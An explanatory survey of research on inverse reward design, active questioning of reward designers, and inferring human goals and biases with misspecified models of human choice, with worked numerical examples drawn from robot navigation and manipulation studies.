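A robot that avoids unfamiliar things also misses good ones, such as a giant pot of gold. In the lava example, the detour saves 6 points if the strange cell is worth −10, but loses 4 if it is worth 0 and 14 if it is worth +10. If the three values really are equally likely, the detour loses 4 points on average.

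Caution makes more sense if unfamiliar things are more likely to cause great harm than great benefit, but the robot could include that belief in its prior. If the three equally likely weights were −100, 0 and +10, the shortcut would be worth −34 on average, so even a planner that maximises expected reward would take the detour. The worst-case rule is useful when the designer can't say how bad the surprises might be.

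Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their rewards are linear in the features, and the method can't do well unless the set of possible rewards includes a reasonable approximation to the true one. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no linear reward would express what Alice wants. They also assume that designers make independent, random errors, so a designer who always underestimates how close a robot can come to people without alarming them doesn't fit their model. They suggest testing the model with people and having the robot ask the designer follow-up questions.

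### Asking the designer about bad options

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed the idea of asking questions. In its example, Alice tunes a program that buys flights and stops when it picks the one she wants, a non-stop flight for $7. She dislikes overnight flights but forgot to penalise them, because the program never wrongly picked one during training. Inverse reward design can infer that the $7 flight is best in training, but it can't tell how much she minds flying overnight.

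The robot therefore asks the designer to choose between two reward functions that are both wrong. Under one, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and under the other, an $8 daytime flight. If she prefers the second, the robot learns something about her dislike of overnight flights that it couldn't learn from her final reward function. With a perfectly rational designer, ordinary inverse reward design identifies only the best available function, so five functions allow at most five findings. Comparing the functions two at a time can establish their full ranking, which is one of 120 possible orders.

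The robot picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty from the first section. The first term is larger for questions whose answers the robot can't predict. The second subtracts the part of that unpredictability that comes from the designer's indecision. If Alice is equally likely to give either answer because she finds both flights equally bad, the two terms cancel and the robot learns nothing from the question. If half the possible true rewards make one answer certain and half make the other certain, the question yields one bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers.

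Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on a choice among 100 flights and on navigation in a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid, using 20 questions in each experiment. They measured regret, the true reward a robot loses by not knowing the true reward function. After as few as five questions, even small questions chosen at random led to lower regret in new environments than full inverse reward design. Larger questions did better at first because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training. Choosing questions by how much information they were expected to provide reduced regret further, and a step-by-step search that needed little computation worked as well as comparing 10,000 random questions.

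In another kind of question, the robot fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to tune one or a few. Even when these questions involved only simple linear rewards, the robot could infer a true reward with hundreds of interactions between features. When the robot wrongly assumed that the true reward was also linear, it became confident but performed badly in new environments.

All the answers came from a program that followed the same formula the robot used to interpret them, with the same β. Real designers may answer less consistently, especially when a question has many options. A person might also take longer to answer five questions than to write one reward function, but the study couldn't measure this. Questions about a map without lava also can't reveal what a designer thinks of lava, because no answer depends on it.

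### One environment at a time

There is evidence from real people for a different way of saving effort. Designers usually tune one reward function until it works in several test environments, and a change that fixes one environment often breaks another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate function for each environment. The robot then combines them, treating each as independent evidence about a common true reward:

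P(θ | w₁, …, w_N) ∝ P(θ) × P(w₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(w_N | θ, M_N)

A rough calculation shows why tuning the sliders for each environment separately might be easier. Suppose a random setting works in any given environment with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then works in all five with probability 0.0024. Random tuning would take about 410 attempts on average to find one setting that works in all five, but about 17 in total to find a setting for each. People don't tune at random, but they face the same difficulty.

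In the first study, 30 people adjusted sliders for a robot on a grid with several terrains. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone used both methods. Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and people rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Separate design still led to significantly lower regret when the researchers also applied the Bayesian inference to the jointly designed functions, so its advantage didn't come only from the inference.

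Ratner and colleagues varied the grid task in three further studies of 80 people each. Separate design took 25.7% less time on average and led to 43.6% less regret. It helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With all five present, each small problem was about as hard as the whole, and with only two, both methods were easy. When people had 3, 7 or 9 environments instead of 5, the difference in time was not significant, though separate design still led to less regret and felt easier. In one version of the abstract, Ratner and colleagues write that separate design "outperforms" joint design, but in the conference proceedings they write that it "compares favorably". The later studies fit the softer wording better, at least for time.

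These are the clearest savings in human effort from this kind of designer model. However, the researchers showed participants the path the robot should take, and participants only had to find weights that produced it. A real designer also has to decide what the robot should do, and may not know until something goes wrong. The robot in these studies planned with the average of the inferred rewards, so the results are not evidence about avoiding lava.

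### Finding the missing situations

Asking a designer questions can reveal how they value lava only if lava appears in the questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot propose a new environment, chosen so that the rewards it still considers possible would be easiest to tell apart. The designer sees how the robot behaves there and revises the reward function. In a simulated merging task, these environments tended to expose mistakes in the current reward function. Some of them looked easy. In one, the robot crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

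Fourteen robotics experts then designed reward functions for the same task over four rounds. Their functions led to fewer violations, such as collisions or driving off the road, when the robot picked the environments by this method than when it picked them at random or chose the most crowded ones. Several suggested environments also exposed near misses and other poor driving that a search for rule violations would have overlooked, because they broke none of the written criteria. The experts came from the researchers' own institution, and the study did not measure how much working time the method saved. The robot also needs a large set of possible environments to choose from, and it can't suggest one with lava if the set doesn't include any.

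In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot keep asking questions after deployment. The robot collects the environments it encounters into batches, asks about each batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In a simulated grid, the earlier active method needed about 50 questions in one environment to approach the best possible performance, and it never identified the true reward exactly. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 inferences, depending on the size and number of batches.

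Each inference in that range is one answer, because the designer answers every question separately for each environment in the batch. The 30 inferences came from six questions in five environments, and the 10 came from one question in ten environments. The comparison is therefore between about 50 answers and 10 to 30. Liampas also tried asking for one overall answer per batch, but the robot never settled on a reward function. When each new batch introduced features absent from the earlier ones, the robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best performance. It had learned about new features, such as lava, after encountering them, which the earlier active method can't do with a single training environment.

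All these answers were simulated, and the earlier method used one of its weaker ways of choosing questions because the better ones needed too much computation. The cautious planner also showed what Liampas calls *blindness to success*, in which a robot values certainty so much that it neglects its task. One of his planners takes the average of the possible rewards and subtracts their variance multiplied by a coefficient. In the lava example, the variance for the shortcut is about 67, so any coefficient above 0.06 makes the robot take the detour. With a coefficient of 1, the robot would walk up to 70 steps to avoid a single unfamiliar cell, compared with at most 13 under the worst-case planner.

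### Reward functions written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions as program code, and recent methods try to handle uncertainty in that code. Yang et al. (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Design Process*, combine a language model, which works out the logic of the reward, with Bayesian optimisation, which searches for good numerical settings in few trials. On 35 simulated tasks, they report better reward functions and a more efficient design process than with earlier automated methods. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that looks for the most uncertain parts of the code and refines those first. These methods use uncertainty to improve the reward function while it is being written, whereas in inverse reward design the robot remains uncertain about the finished function and accounts for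 this when it acts.

*RHyVE* (2026) is closer to that idea because it treats rewards from language models as hypotheses to verify. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) works in the opposite direction, using a language model to find reward code that explains an expert's recorded behaviour. This form of inverse reinforcement learning has the advantage that an engineer can read the code and might notice that it omits lava.

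*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026) also treats the written reward as an imperfect proxy for the true reward, which it models as a random variable the agent doesn't know. It assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment. In inverse reward design, by contrast, the proxy depends on the environment the designer had in mind, and this dependence lets the robot tell where not to trust the proxy.

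The basic assumption of inverse reward design could suit reward functions written by a language model quite well. If engineers try these functions in a simulator and keep those that work, the surviving functions are likely to produce good behaviour in that simulator but may be wrong elsewhere. The assumption of independent errors is more doubtful. Suppose a language model writes ten reward functions for ten different rooms, and each lets the robot pass too close to people because the model misjudges how much space they want. If each function favours the wrong weight by 4 to 1, the formula for combining separate designs multiplies these odds to about a million to one, even though all ten functions repeat the same mistake.

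## Inferring what people want with a wrong model of how they choose

Inverse reward design depends on an assumption about how designers make mistakes. A robot that infers someone's goal from their actions needs a similar assumption, because people sometimes act in ways that don't serve their goals. Ho and Griffiths distinguish *forward models*, which predict actions from goals, from *inverse models*, which infer goals from actions. A false assumption about how people make mistakes can cause errors in either kind. A car merging ahead of a driver mainly needs to predict what the driver will do in the next few seconds. A household robot that acts on someone's behalf needs to infer what they want, and it can get this wrong even if it predicts all their actions correctly.

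### Opposite goals, identical actions

Suppose that a pedestrian always keeps well away from a delivery robot. At least three explanations fit.

| What the pedestrian wants | How the pedestrian chooses |
|---|---|
| To stay away from robots | Takes the best option for that goal |
| To be close to robots | Takes the worst option for that goal |
| Nothing in particular | Keeps away out of fixed habit |

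These explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching for longer or in other streets. But a considerate robot should keep its distance from someone who dislikes robots and come closer to someone who likes them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns the reward function into the policy, even if only by ignoring it and always returning π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. This holds even if the robot knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not help.

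The noisily rational model contains the same ambiguity. The probabilities in a single choice depend on β × Q, which stays the same if β and Q both change sign. Engineers require β to be positive, and only this constraint keeps the robot from concluding that the pedestrian likes robots and chooses badly.

### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Adding two minus signs to a program for a sensible pair turns it into a program for the opposite pair, which has the reverse reward function and a planner that acts against the reward it is given. The two programs are almost equally long, so preferring short programs does not distinguish what someone wants from what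 they want to avoid.

Some absurd pairs are probably shorter still. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the person's policy. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and assumes they always choose the action with the highest immediate reward. Both need little more than a description of the person's behaviour, which every pair that fits has to produce anyway. A sensible pair must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that this makes the sensible pair longer, but their argument about minus signs doesn't depend on the conjecture. Both arguments assume a reasonable programming language, since the sensible pair could be a one-character program in a language invented for that purpose.

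In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand that Bob can beat only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and think, given the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this hand, yet calling is sensible under both.

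A friend who had watched Alice in other games could probably tell which it was, but only by relying on assumptions about how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people must share some because they often agree about what others want. A robot needs them too. The noisily rational model makes one such assumption, that people choose better options more often, but it is often wrong about how people err. This matters in practice to the extent that it makes the robot misjudge what people want.

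### Errors that leave the goal intact

Some errors in the model of how people choose are harmless. In the pedestrian example from the first section, a person values a metre of clearance at θ seconds of walking time. Suppose θ is really 1.2 and β is 3, but the robot assumes β is 1. If it estimates separate weights for clearance and time from many choices at both spots, it gets 3.6 and 3 instead of 1.2 and 1. Both are three times too large, but their ratio is correct, so the robot ranks every path as the person does.

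The same error does harm if the robot fixes the weight on time at 1, as in the original example. The robot can then match the person's choices at the first spot only by setting θ = 1.6, and it wrongly concludes that the person would rather take the detour at the second spot. The scale also matters when a robot weighs one person's interests against another's, as the courteous car did.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate examine which wrong human models still lead to the right goal. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they examine how strongly such errors affect the inferred reward.

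### What short-sighted people reveal

A mistake about how far ahead someone plans is more serious. Suppose an office worker can walk two steps to a vending machine or six steps to a café. The worker values the machine at 2 and the café at 4, but plans only four steps ahead and so never considers the café. The robot assumes the worker considers both, with β = 1, and starts with even odds that the café is worth 1 or 4. After seeing three trips to the machine, it gives the correct value, 4, a probability of only 0.004. A robot that knew how far ahead the worker plans would have stayed at 0.5, because the worker would use the machine either way.

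If the robot's hypotheses also include much lower values for the café, it will eventually predict trips to the machine almost perfectly. It will also infer with high confidence that the worker dislikes the café, and so will fetch lunch from the wrong place. The predictions fail only when something changes, for example if the worker moves to a desk within four steps of the café.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied many such biases in simulation. With real people, they would have had no reliable way to check the inferred reward, because nobody knows a person's true reward function. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state for a perfect planner:

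V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

Here P gives the probability of each next state s′, r is the immediate reward, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Changing different parts of the equation models different kinds of irrational people. Replacing the maximum with a softer choice rule models someone who decides noisily, altering P models an optimist or someone who overestimates their control over events, and lowering γ models someone short-sighted.

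In random environments with ten states and 64 possible reward functions, every bias except a version of prospect theory made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, as long as the robot knew the bias exactly. One reason is that perfectly rational choices reveal only which option is better. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always picks tea, whether by a margin of 0.5 or 3. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks tea 62% of the time when the margin is 0.5 and 95% of the time when it is 3, so enough choices reveal how strong the preference is.

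In a simulated merge, a driver's short-sightedness helped a robot infer the reward function. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four reward functions in the test. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise, so the robot could learn something about the reward from that choice.

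| Steps the driver planned ahead | Robot's log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

With four possible rewards, 0.25 is no better than guessing. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, though they have not tried this with anyone.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When the robot treated biased people as noisily rational, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. The robot assumed β = 10, which made its inferences confident, and log loss is especially high for confident mistakes. A lower β might have made the results look better, but only because the robot would have reached the wrong conclusion more slowly.

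When the robot knew the type of bias but not its strength, it often did much better than with the noisily rational model. It also did better when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a low discount factor γ. Engineers may therefore get much of the benefit of modeling a bias from knowing roughly how people go wrong.

### Mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher

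People also behave differently when they know a robot is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot trying to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, an ordinary person might be equally likely to walk on the grass or the pavement, while someone teaching the robot would always walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both would take the pavement.

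Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is ordinary, the probability that grass is allowed falls to one third. If it assumes the person is a teacher, the probability falls to zero. So if grass is allowed and an ordinary person just happened to take the pavement, a robot that assumes a teacher will be certain of the wrong answer.

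Milli and Dragan prove that assuming an ordinary person is the safer mistake. Let U(person, robot) be how well the two do together, and call a robot *literal* if it assumes an ordinary person and *pedagogic* if it assumes a teacher. Then

U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, literal) ≥ U(ordinary, pedagogic)

The first inequality holds because a teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the pair does at least as well as the literal robot does with an ordinary person. The second holds because the literal robot makes the best possible use of an ordinary person's behaviour. The proof assumes that each person matches one of the two models.

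They tested the result on existing data from 60 people, who had moved through a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or lost them points. Some people earned points only for their own path. The others, the teachers, knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also receive the learner's points. The robot then had to work out which colours were safe. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with ordinary people than the literal robot did with teachers. But even with teachers, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly.

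Some of the people asked to teach may not have done so, since the teacher model described only 70% of them better than the ordinary model did. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people who taught and people who didn't, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. Real teachers must therefore have departed from the model in other ways that reduced the pedagogic robot's accuracy more.

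### Better predictions and worse inferences

The teacher model predicted the teachers' actions better than the ordinary model did, but it did not make the robot any better at working out which colours were safe. A mixture of the two models predicted the teachers' actions far better than either model alone, but it did not improve the pedagogic robot's inferences either.

Milli and Dragan also construct a case in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring goals. To adapt their case to the delivery robot, suppose it meets three pedestrians who dislike robots and six who don't mind them. Model A matches the observed behaviour exactly, while Model B swaps two of the rates.

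| | Wide path | Stops | Straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes robots, observed and in both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Doesn't mind, observed and in Model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Doesn't mind, in Model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as Model B does. A wide or straight path reveals the pedestrian's attitude under both models, so their inferences differ only for the three pedestrians who stopped. If the robot starts with even odds on each pedestrian's attitude, the odds stay even under Model A, and the probability of getting all three right is 1/8, or 0.125. Under Model B, the odds become two to one for "doesn't mind", which is correct for two of the three, so the probability of getting all three right is 4/27, or 0.148. Milli and Dragan's published figure for Model B contains a small error, but the corrected figure still supports their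 claim.

Model B does better because its error offsets an error in the robot's starting odds. The robot treats pedestrians who mind robots and those who don't as equally common, when those who don't are twice as common. If the robot started with the correct odds, Model A would do better, at 0.148 to Model B's 0.128. Improving one part of a robot's model of people can therefore make its conclusions worse while another part is still wrong.

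### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a nearly correct human model can still lead a robot to infer a badly wrong reward. For tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, they prove that for any data set there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close as one likes to the model, but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. They construct this person by making the exact actions in the data much more likely than the model predicts, but only under the person's true reward. These actions cover a tiny part of the range of possible actions, so the person's overall behaviour stays close to the model, but they are the only actions the robot has seen.

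Real people are unlikely to deviate at exactly the recorded actions, so Hong and colleagues looked for conditions that exclude such cases. Let θ\* be the person's true reward parameters and θ̃ the robot's estimate. Let D be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model would predict if it had θ\*. Then, averaged over data sets,

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ 2D/c

The constant c measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values, θ̃. With plenty of data, the same bound follows from a short argument. No model can predict better than the person's true policy, and the robot's model with θ\* predicts worse than that policy by D. Moving from θ\* to θ̃ can therefore improve the fit by at most D. If θ\* and θ̃ are a distance d apart, the move improves the fit by at least cd²/2, so cd²/2 can't exceed D. If D = 0.01 and c = 0.5,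 the estimate is off by at most 0.2. In the puddle example, D is about 1.3 because the model gave the pedestrian only a 27% chance of taking the path they always took, so the bound allows a large error.

The condition behind c implies that once increasing a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show a three-by-three grid that violates this condition, where going up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. They also assume that the data identify the reward uniquely, which excludes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

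In simulated grids and a moon-landing game, the robot inferred the reward more accurately when its model of the human was more accurate. To test this with real behaviour, the researchers recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a behaviour clone on all the recordings. The robot had to infer where the landing pad was. People often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of the pad's position improved steadily as the researchers shifted its human model from near-perfect play towards the clone.

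This is only moderate evidence about better human models in general. The clone stood in for the people, and the model was moved straight towards it, so the error was bound to be small by the end. Researchers who improve a human model don't know exactly how people choose, so they may fix one error and leave another that the first had been offsetting. Hong and colleagues write that under their condition a better model will "monotonically" improve the inferred reward, but the theorem only proves that the upper bound on the error falls, and the actual error can still rise as long as it stays within that bound.

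### Learning the biases instead of assuming them

If engineers don't know which systematic mistakes people make, the robot could try to learn them. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) replaced the fixed planner with one whose parameters the robot could adjust to fit demonstrations. This could give a more accurate reward than a wrong assumption did. But an adjustable planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation reduced accuracy far more than the learning improved it. They concluded that robots need a middle ground between learning purely from data and relying on known human biases.

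Learning the planner doesn't avoid the impossibility result either. The method used demonstrations from several similar tasks, which helps only if people plan the same way in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a manuscript on the same problem that made two assumptions: that people are close to noisily rational, and that the robot can learn the planner from supervised examples, where it knows what the person wanted. With either one, the robot could work out what the pedestrian who keeps away wants. If it knows from one task that this person picks good options, it can rule out a pedestrian who loves robots and always chooses badly, provided that the person plans the same way in the street.

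### Estimating what a driver overlooks

Banerjee and colleagues take the opposite approach, assuming that the reward is known and estimating the bias. In their *attention-aware inverse planning*, a driver first chooses which objects to notice, then plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of noticing a set of objects C is

P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + Σ λᵢφᵢ(C))

V(C) is how well the resulting plan works in the real situation, and |C| is the number of objects in the set, which represents mental effort. Each φᵢ is a feature of the set, such as the number of ice patches in it, and λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing objects of that kind. The robot looks for the λ values that make the observed driving most probable.

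With 1,000 simulated drivers on a grid, the method recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well, but biases about parked cars less accurately. Because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large, drivers usually noticed parked cars whatever their bias, and little about that bias could be inferred from their behaviour.

The researchers also gave standard inverse reinforcement learning the true reward and let it add bonuses for driving on ice, to test whether a false goal could account for the inattention. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly used one of them, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the destination. In this test, ignoring attention made even the predictions of the driver's behavior less accurate.

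In a larger test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different biases in ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each driver noticed only one other vehicle at a time. The method reliably recovered the biases from 80 short drives per driver, or about 12 minutes of driving, which was the least it needed to converge. Real drivers may well require more data, because the simulated drivers followed the same attention model that the method uses. The method also can't yet estimate goals and attention together, so it requires knowing beforehand how much the driver wants to avoid a crash.

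## A robot that checks whether its model of the person still fits

Banerjee and colleagues had to know in advance what kinds of things a driver might overlook. Engineers can't list every reason a person might depart from a model, but a robot can at least detect when its predictions start to fail. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) gave a small quadcopter this ability. It had to fly across a room where a person was walking, and its model assumed that the person was taking the shortest route to a known place. That assumption fails if the person swerves around spilt coffee that the quadcopter hasn't detected.

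The quadcopter lowers β, the rationality coefficient in the noisily rational model, without trying to work out why the person swerved. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing, regardless of how rational the person actually is. Walking around a spill is sensible, but a model that doesn't include the spill explains the detour poorly, so the robot should predict the person's next steps less precisely.

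### Updating β after each step

The robot keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten values of β. After it sees the person at position x take step u, it applies Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(u | x, β) b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) b(β′)

In the quadcopter's model, the value of a step is minus the total distance the person still has to walk. A one-metre step directly away from the goal makes the walk two metres longer than a one-metre step towards it, so the step towards the goal has a value 2 higher. Suppose these are the only two options and β is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2.

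The person steps towards the goal with probability 0.55 if β = 0.1 and 0.98 if β = 2. The robot initially gives the two values equal probability, so it predicts a step towards the goal with probability 0.77. If the person then steps away, that step is 25 times as likely under β = 0.1 as under β = 2. The probability of β = 0.1 rises from 0.50 to 0.96, and the predicted probability that the next step is towards the goal falls to 0.57. The robot regains confidence in β = 2 more slowly, because a step towards the goal is only 1.8 times as likely under β = 2 as under β = 0.1. The person has to take six steps towards the goal before β = 2 is again more likely.

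A long run of predictable behaviour could make the robot too slow to react. After 100 steps towards the goal, the person would have to take about 18 steps in the wrong direction to bring the odds back to even. Between observations, Fisac and colleagues therefore move the probabilities slightly back towards equality, which gives old steps less weight. If the probabilities move 1% of the way at each step, two steps in the wrong direction are enough to raise the probability of β = 0.1 to 0.88.

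### From a wider prediction to a wider berth

The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of hitting the person is above 1%. Suppose the robot is planning to cross the person's path in three steps. The table shows where the person might be by then, relative to where they are now.

| Person's position after three steps | Robot certain that β = 2 | Robot that has just seen one step away from the goal |
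|---|---|---|
| 3 m closer to the goal | 94.7% | 19.6% |
| 1 m closer | 5.2% | 39.5% |
| 1 m further away | 0.1% | 32.1% |
| 3 m further away | Less than 0.001% | 8.8% |

A robot that is confident in its model of the person can cross one metre behind the person's current position, but a robot with low confidence in its model has to cross more than three metres behind that position or wait.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10.

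| Walk | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Around a spill unknown to the robot | Greatest when the robot inferred β | Shortest when the robot inferred β |
| To two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter when the robot inferred β |

Surprisingly, the robot with β = 0.05 came closer to people near the spill than the robot that inferred β. The 1% limit may be one reason. If a person were equally likely to be anywhere in the 3.66 m square flight area, the chance of finding them in a given 0.3 m square, the size of the basic collision zone, would be only 0.7%. The planner raises this figure by adding a margin for the quadcopter's own errors, but a very vague prediction can still make every spot look fairly safe.

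The comparison used two extreme values of β, so it doesn't show that inferring β beats a well-chosen fixed value such as 1. The recorded people also couldn't react to the simulated quadcopter. The researchers also flew a real quadcopter around a person, but they reported this as a demonstration, without measurements. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) extended the demonstration to two robots and two people.

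### What the safety guarantee assumes

Fisac and colleagues describe the flight paths as collision-free with high probability. Part of this claim rests on FaSTrack, an earlier method that calculates the furthest a robot can stray from its plan under bounded disturbances such as wind. The planner keeps that whole margin clear. The claim also depends on the predicted probabilities of where the person will be, which are only as accurate as the human model.

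Lowering β prepares the robot better for aimless wandering than for a purposeful walk to a place missing from its model. At β = 0, the model treats the person in the example as equally likely to step in either direction, so seven steps away in a row get a probability of 0.8%, which is below the limit. Someone heading for an unknown door behind them would take those seven steps almost every time. The robot has to rely on updating its prediction as the person moves.

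The planner also underestimates the risk of a whole flight, because it uses the highest collision probability at any single moment. Twenty moments with a 0.9% risk each would count as 0.9%, although the total would be about 16.5% if the risks were independent. Because people move continuously, the risks overlap and the true figure is probably lower. The researchers acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and argue that constant replanning makes up for it. But the 1% limit still doesn't guarantee that the chance of a collision over a whole flight stays below 1%, even if the human model is correct.

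### Pushes that the robot cannot explain

The same idea can protect a robot from learning the wrong lesson. A robot that learns from pushes on its arm can interpret them only in terms of the features it represents. Suppose it carries a cup at a bad angle but represents only the cup's height above the table. When the person twists the cup upright, they also lower it slightly, and the robot concludes that they want it lower.

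Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, estimate β from how efficient the push was:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets the penalty on effort. With k = 2 and λ = 1, a push of 5 units gives β̂ = 1.01 if 4.9 units would have been enough, but only 0.04 if 1 unit would have. A low value suggests that most of the effort went into something the robot doesn't represent.

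The robot then updates its feature weights θ by

θ_new = θ − αp(Φ_pushed − Φ_planned)

Φ_pushed and Φ_planned are the feature totals of the path with and without the push, and α sets the size of the update. p is the probability that the known features explain the push. Earlier methods in effect set p to 1. To learn how β̂ relates to p, the researchers needed pushes whose purpose they knew, so they asked 12 people to correct particular features. β̂ was significantly higher when the corrected feature was among the known ones (p-value 0.0017).

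Another 12 people took part in the user study, correcting an arm that carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret, measured as the difference in features between the robot's path and the desired one (p = 0.001). The weights also shifted less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the right feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. In the survey, people reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

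The survey result makes sense because the robot avoids learning something false from the correction but doesn't learn what the person wanted. It has no feature for the cup's angle, so the person has to correct it again next time. Bobu and colleagues suggest that such a robot could stop and ask for clarification, or switch to a richer set of features that needs more data. Participants also saw the path they were supposed to teach, which made the purpose of each push clearer than it might be in a home.

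### When a wrong model fits well

A person can care about something missing from the model and still behave as the model predicts. Bobu and colleagues found this when they asked people to demonstrate how to carry a cup while keeping it away from their own body. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for the person's body. With one starting position, none of the robot's hypotheses explained the demonstrations, and β was correctly low. With another, some people's paths also avoided the laptop, and from those paths the robot confidently inferred that the person cared about the laptop.

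The same thing happens in the first section's puddle example, where three wide choices wrongly convinced the robot that the pedestrian minded being near it. Suppose the robot now also estimates β, starting with 0.1 and 2 as equally likely values. After the three wide choices, the probability of the wrong preference is 0.91, and the probability of β = 2 has risen to 0.78. The robot has become more confident in its model because the wrong explanation fits well. Three direct walks at the dry spot would lower the probability of β = 2 to 0.36, so the robot needs to see the person in different situations to discover the mistake.

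The robot can also make the opposite error and doubt a feature it knows. Its table feature added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best demonstration would have lowered the cup at once. Because most people lowered it gradually, a single demonstration left the robot unsure of the feature. With all 12 demonstrations, it identified the feature correctly.

The robot can't tell from a low β whether a feature is missing or people don't choose by the noisily rational formula. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) similarly criticizes the method for never checking whether its model reflects how people decide, and proposes using the timing of corrections as a further clue to the person's goal.

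### Too cautious among several people

Low confidence makes prediction computationally demanding in a crowded room. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, tracked β and the goal jointly for each person. They represented possible futures with 8,192 simulated walkers, moved in parallel on a graphics processor. This produced about 125 predictions a second for one person. They report a speed-up of up to 300 times, but that is relative to unoptimised code on an ordinary processor. The speed-up over compiled code on that ordinary processor is about 30 times, based on their timings.

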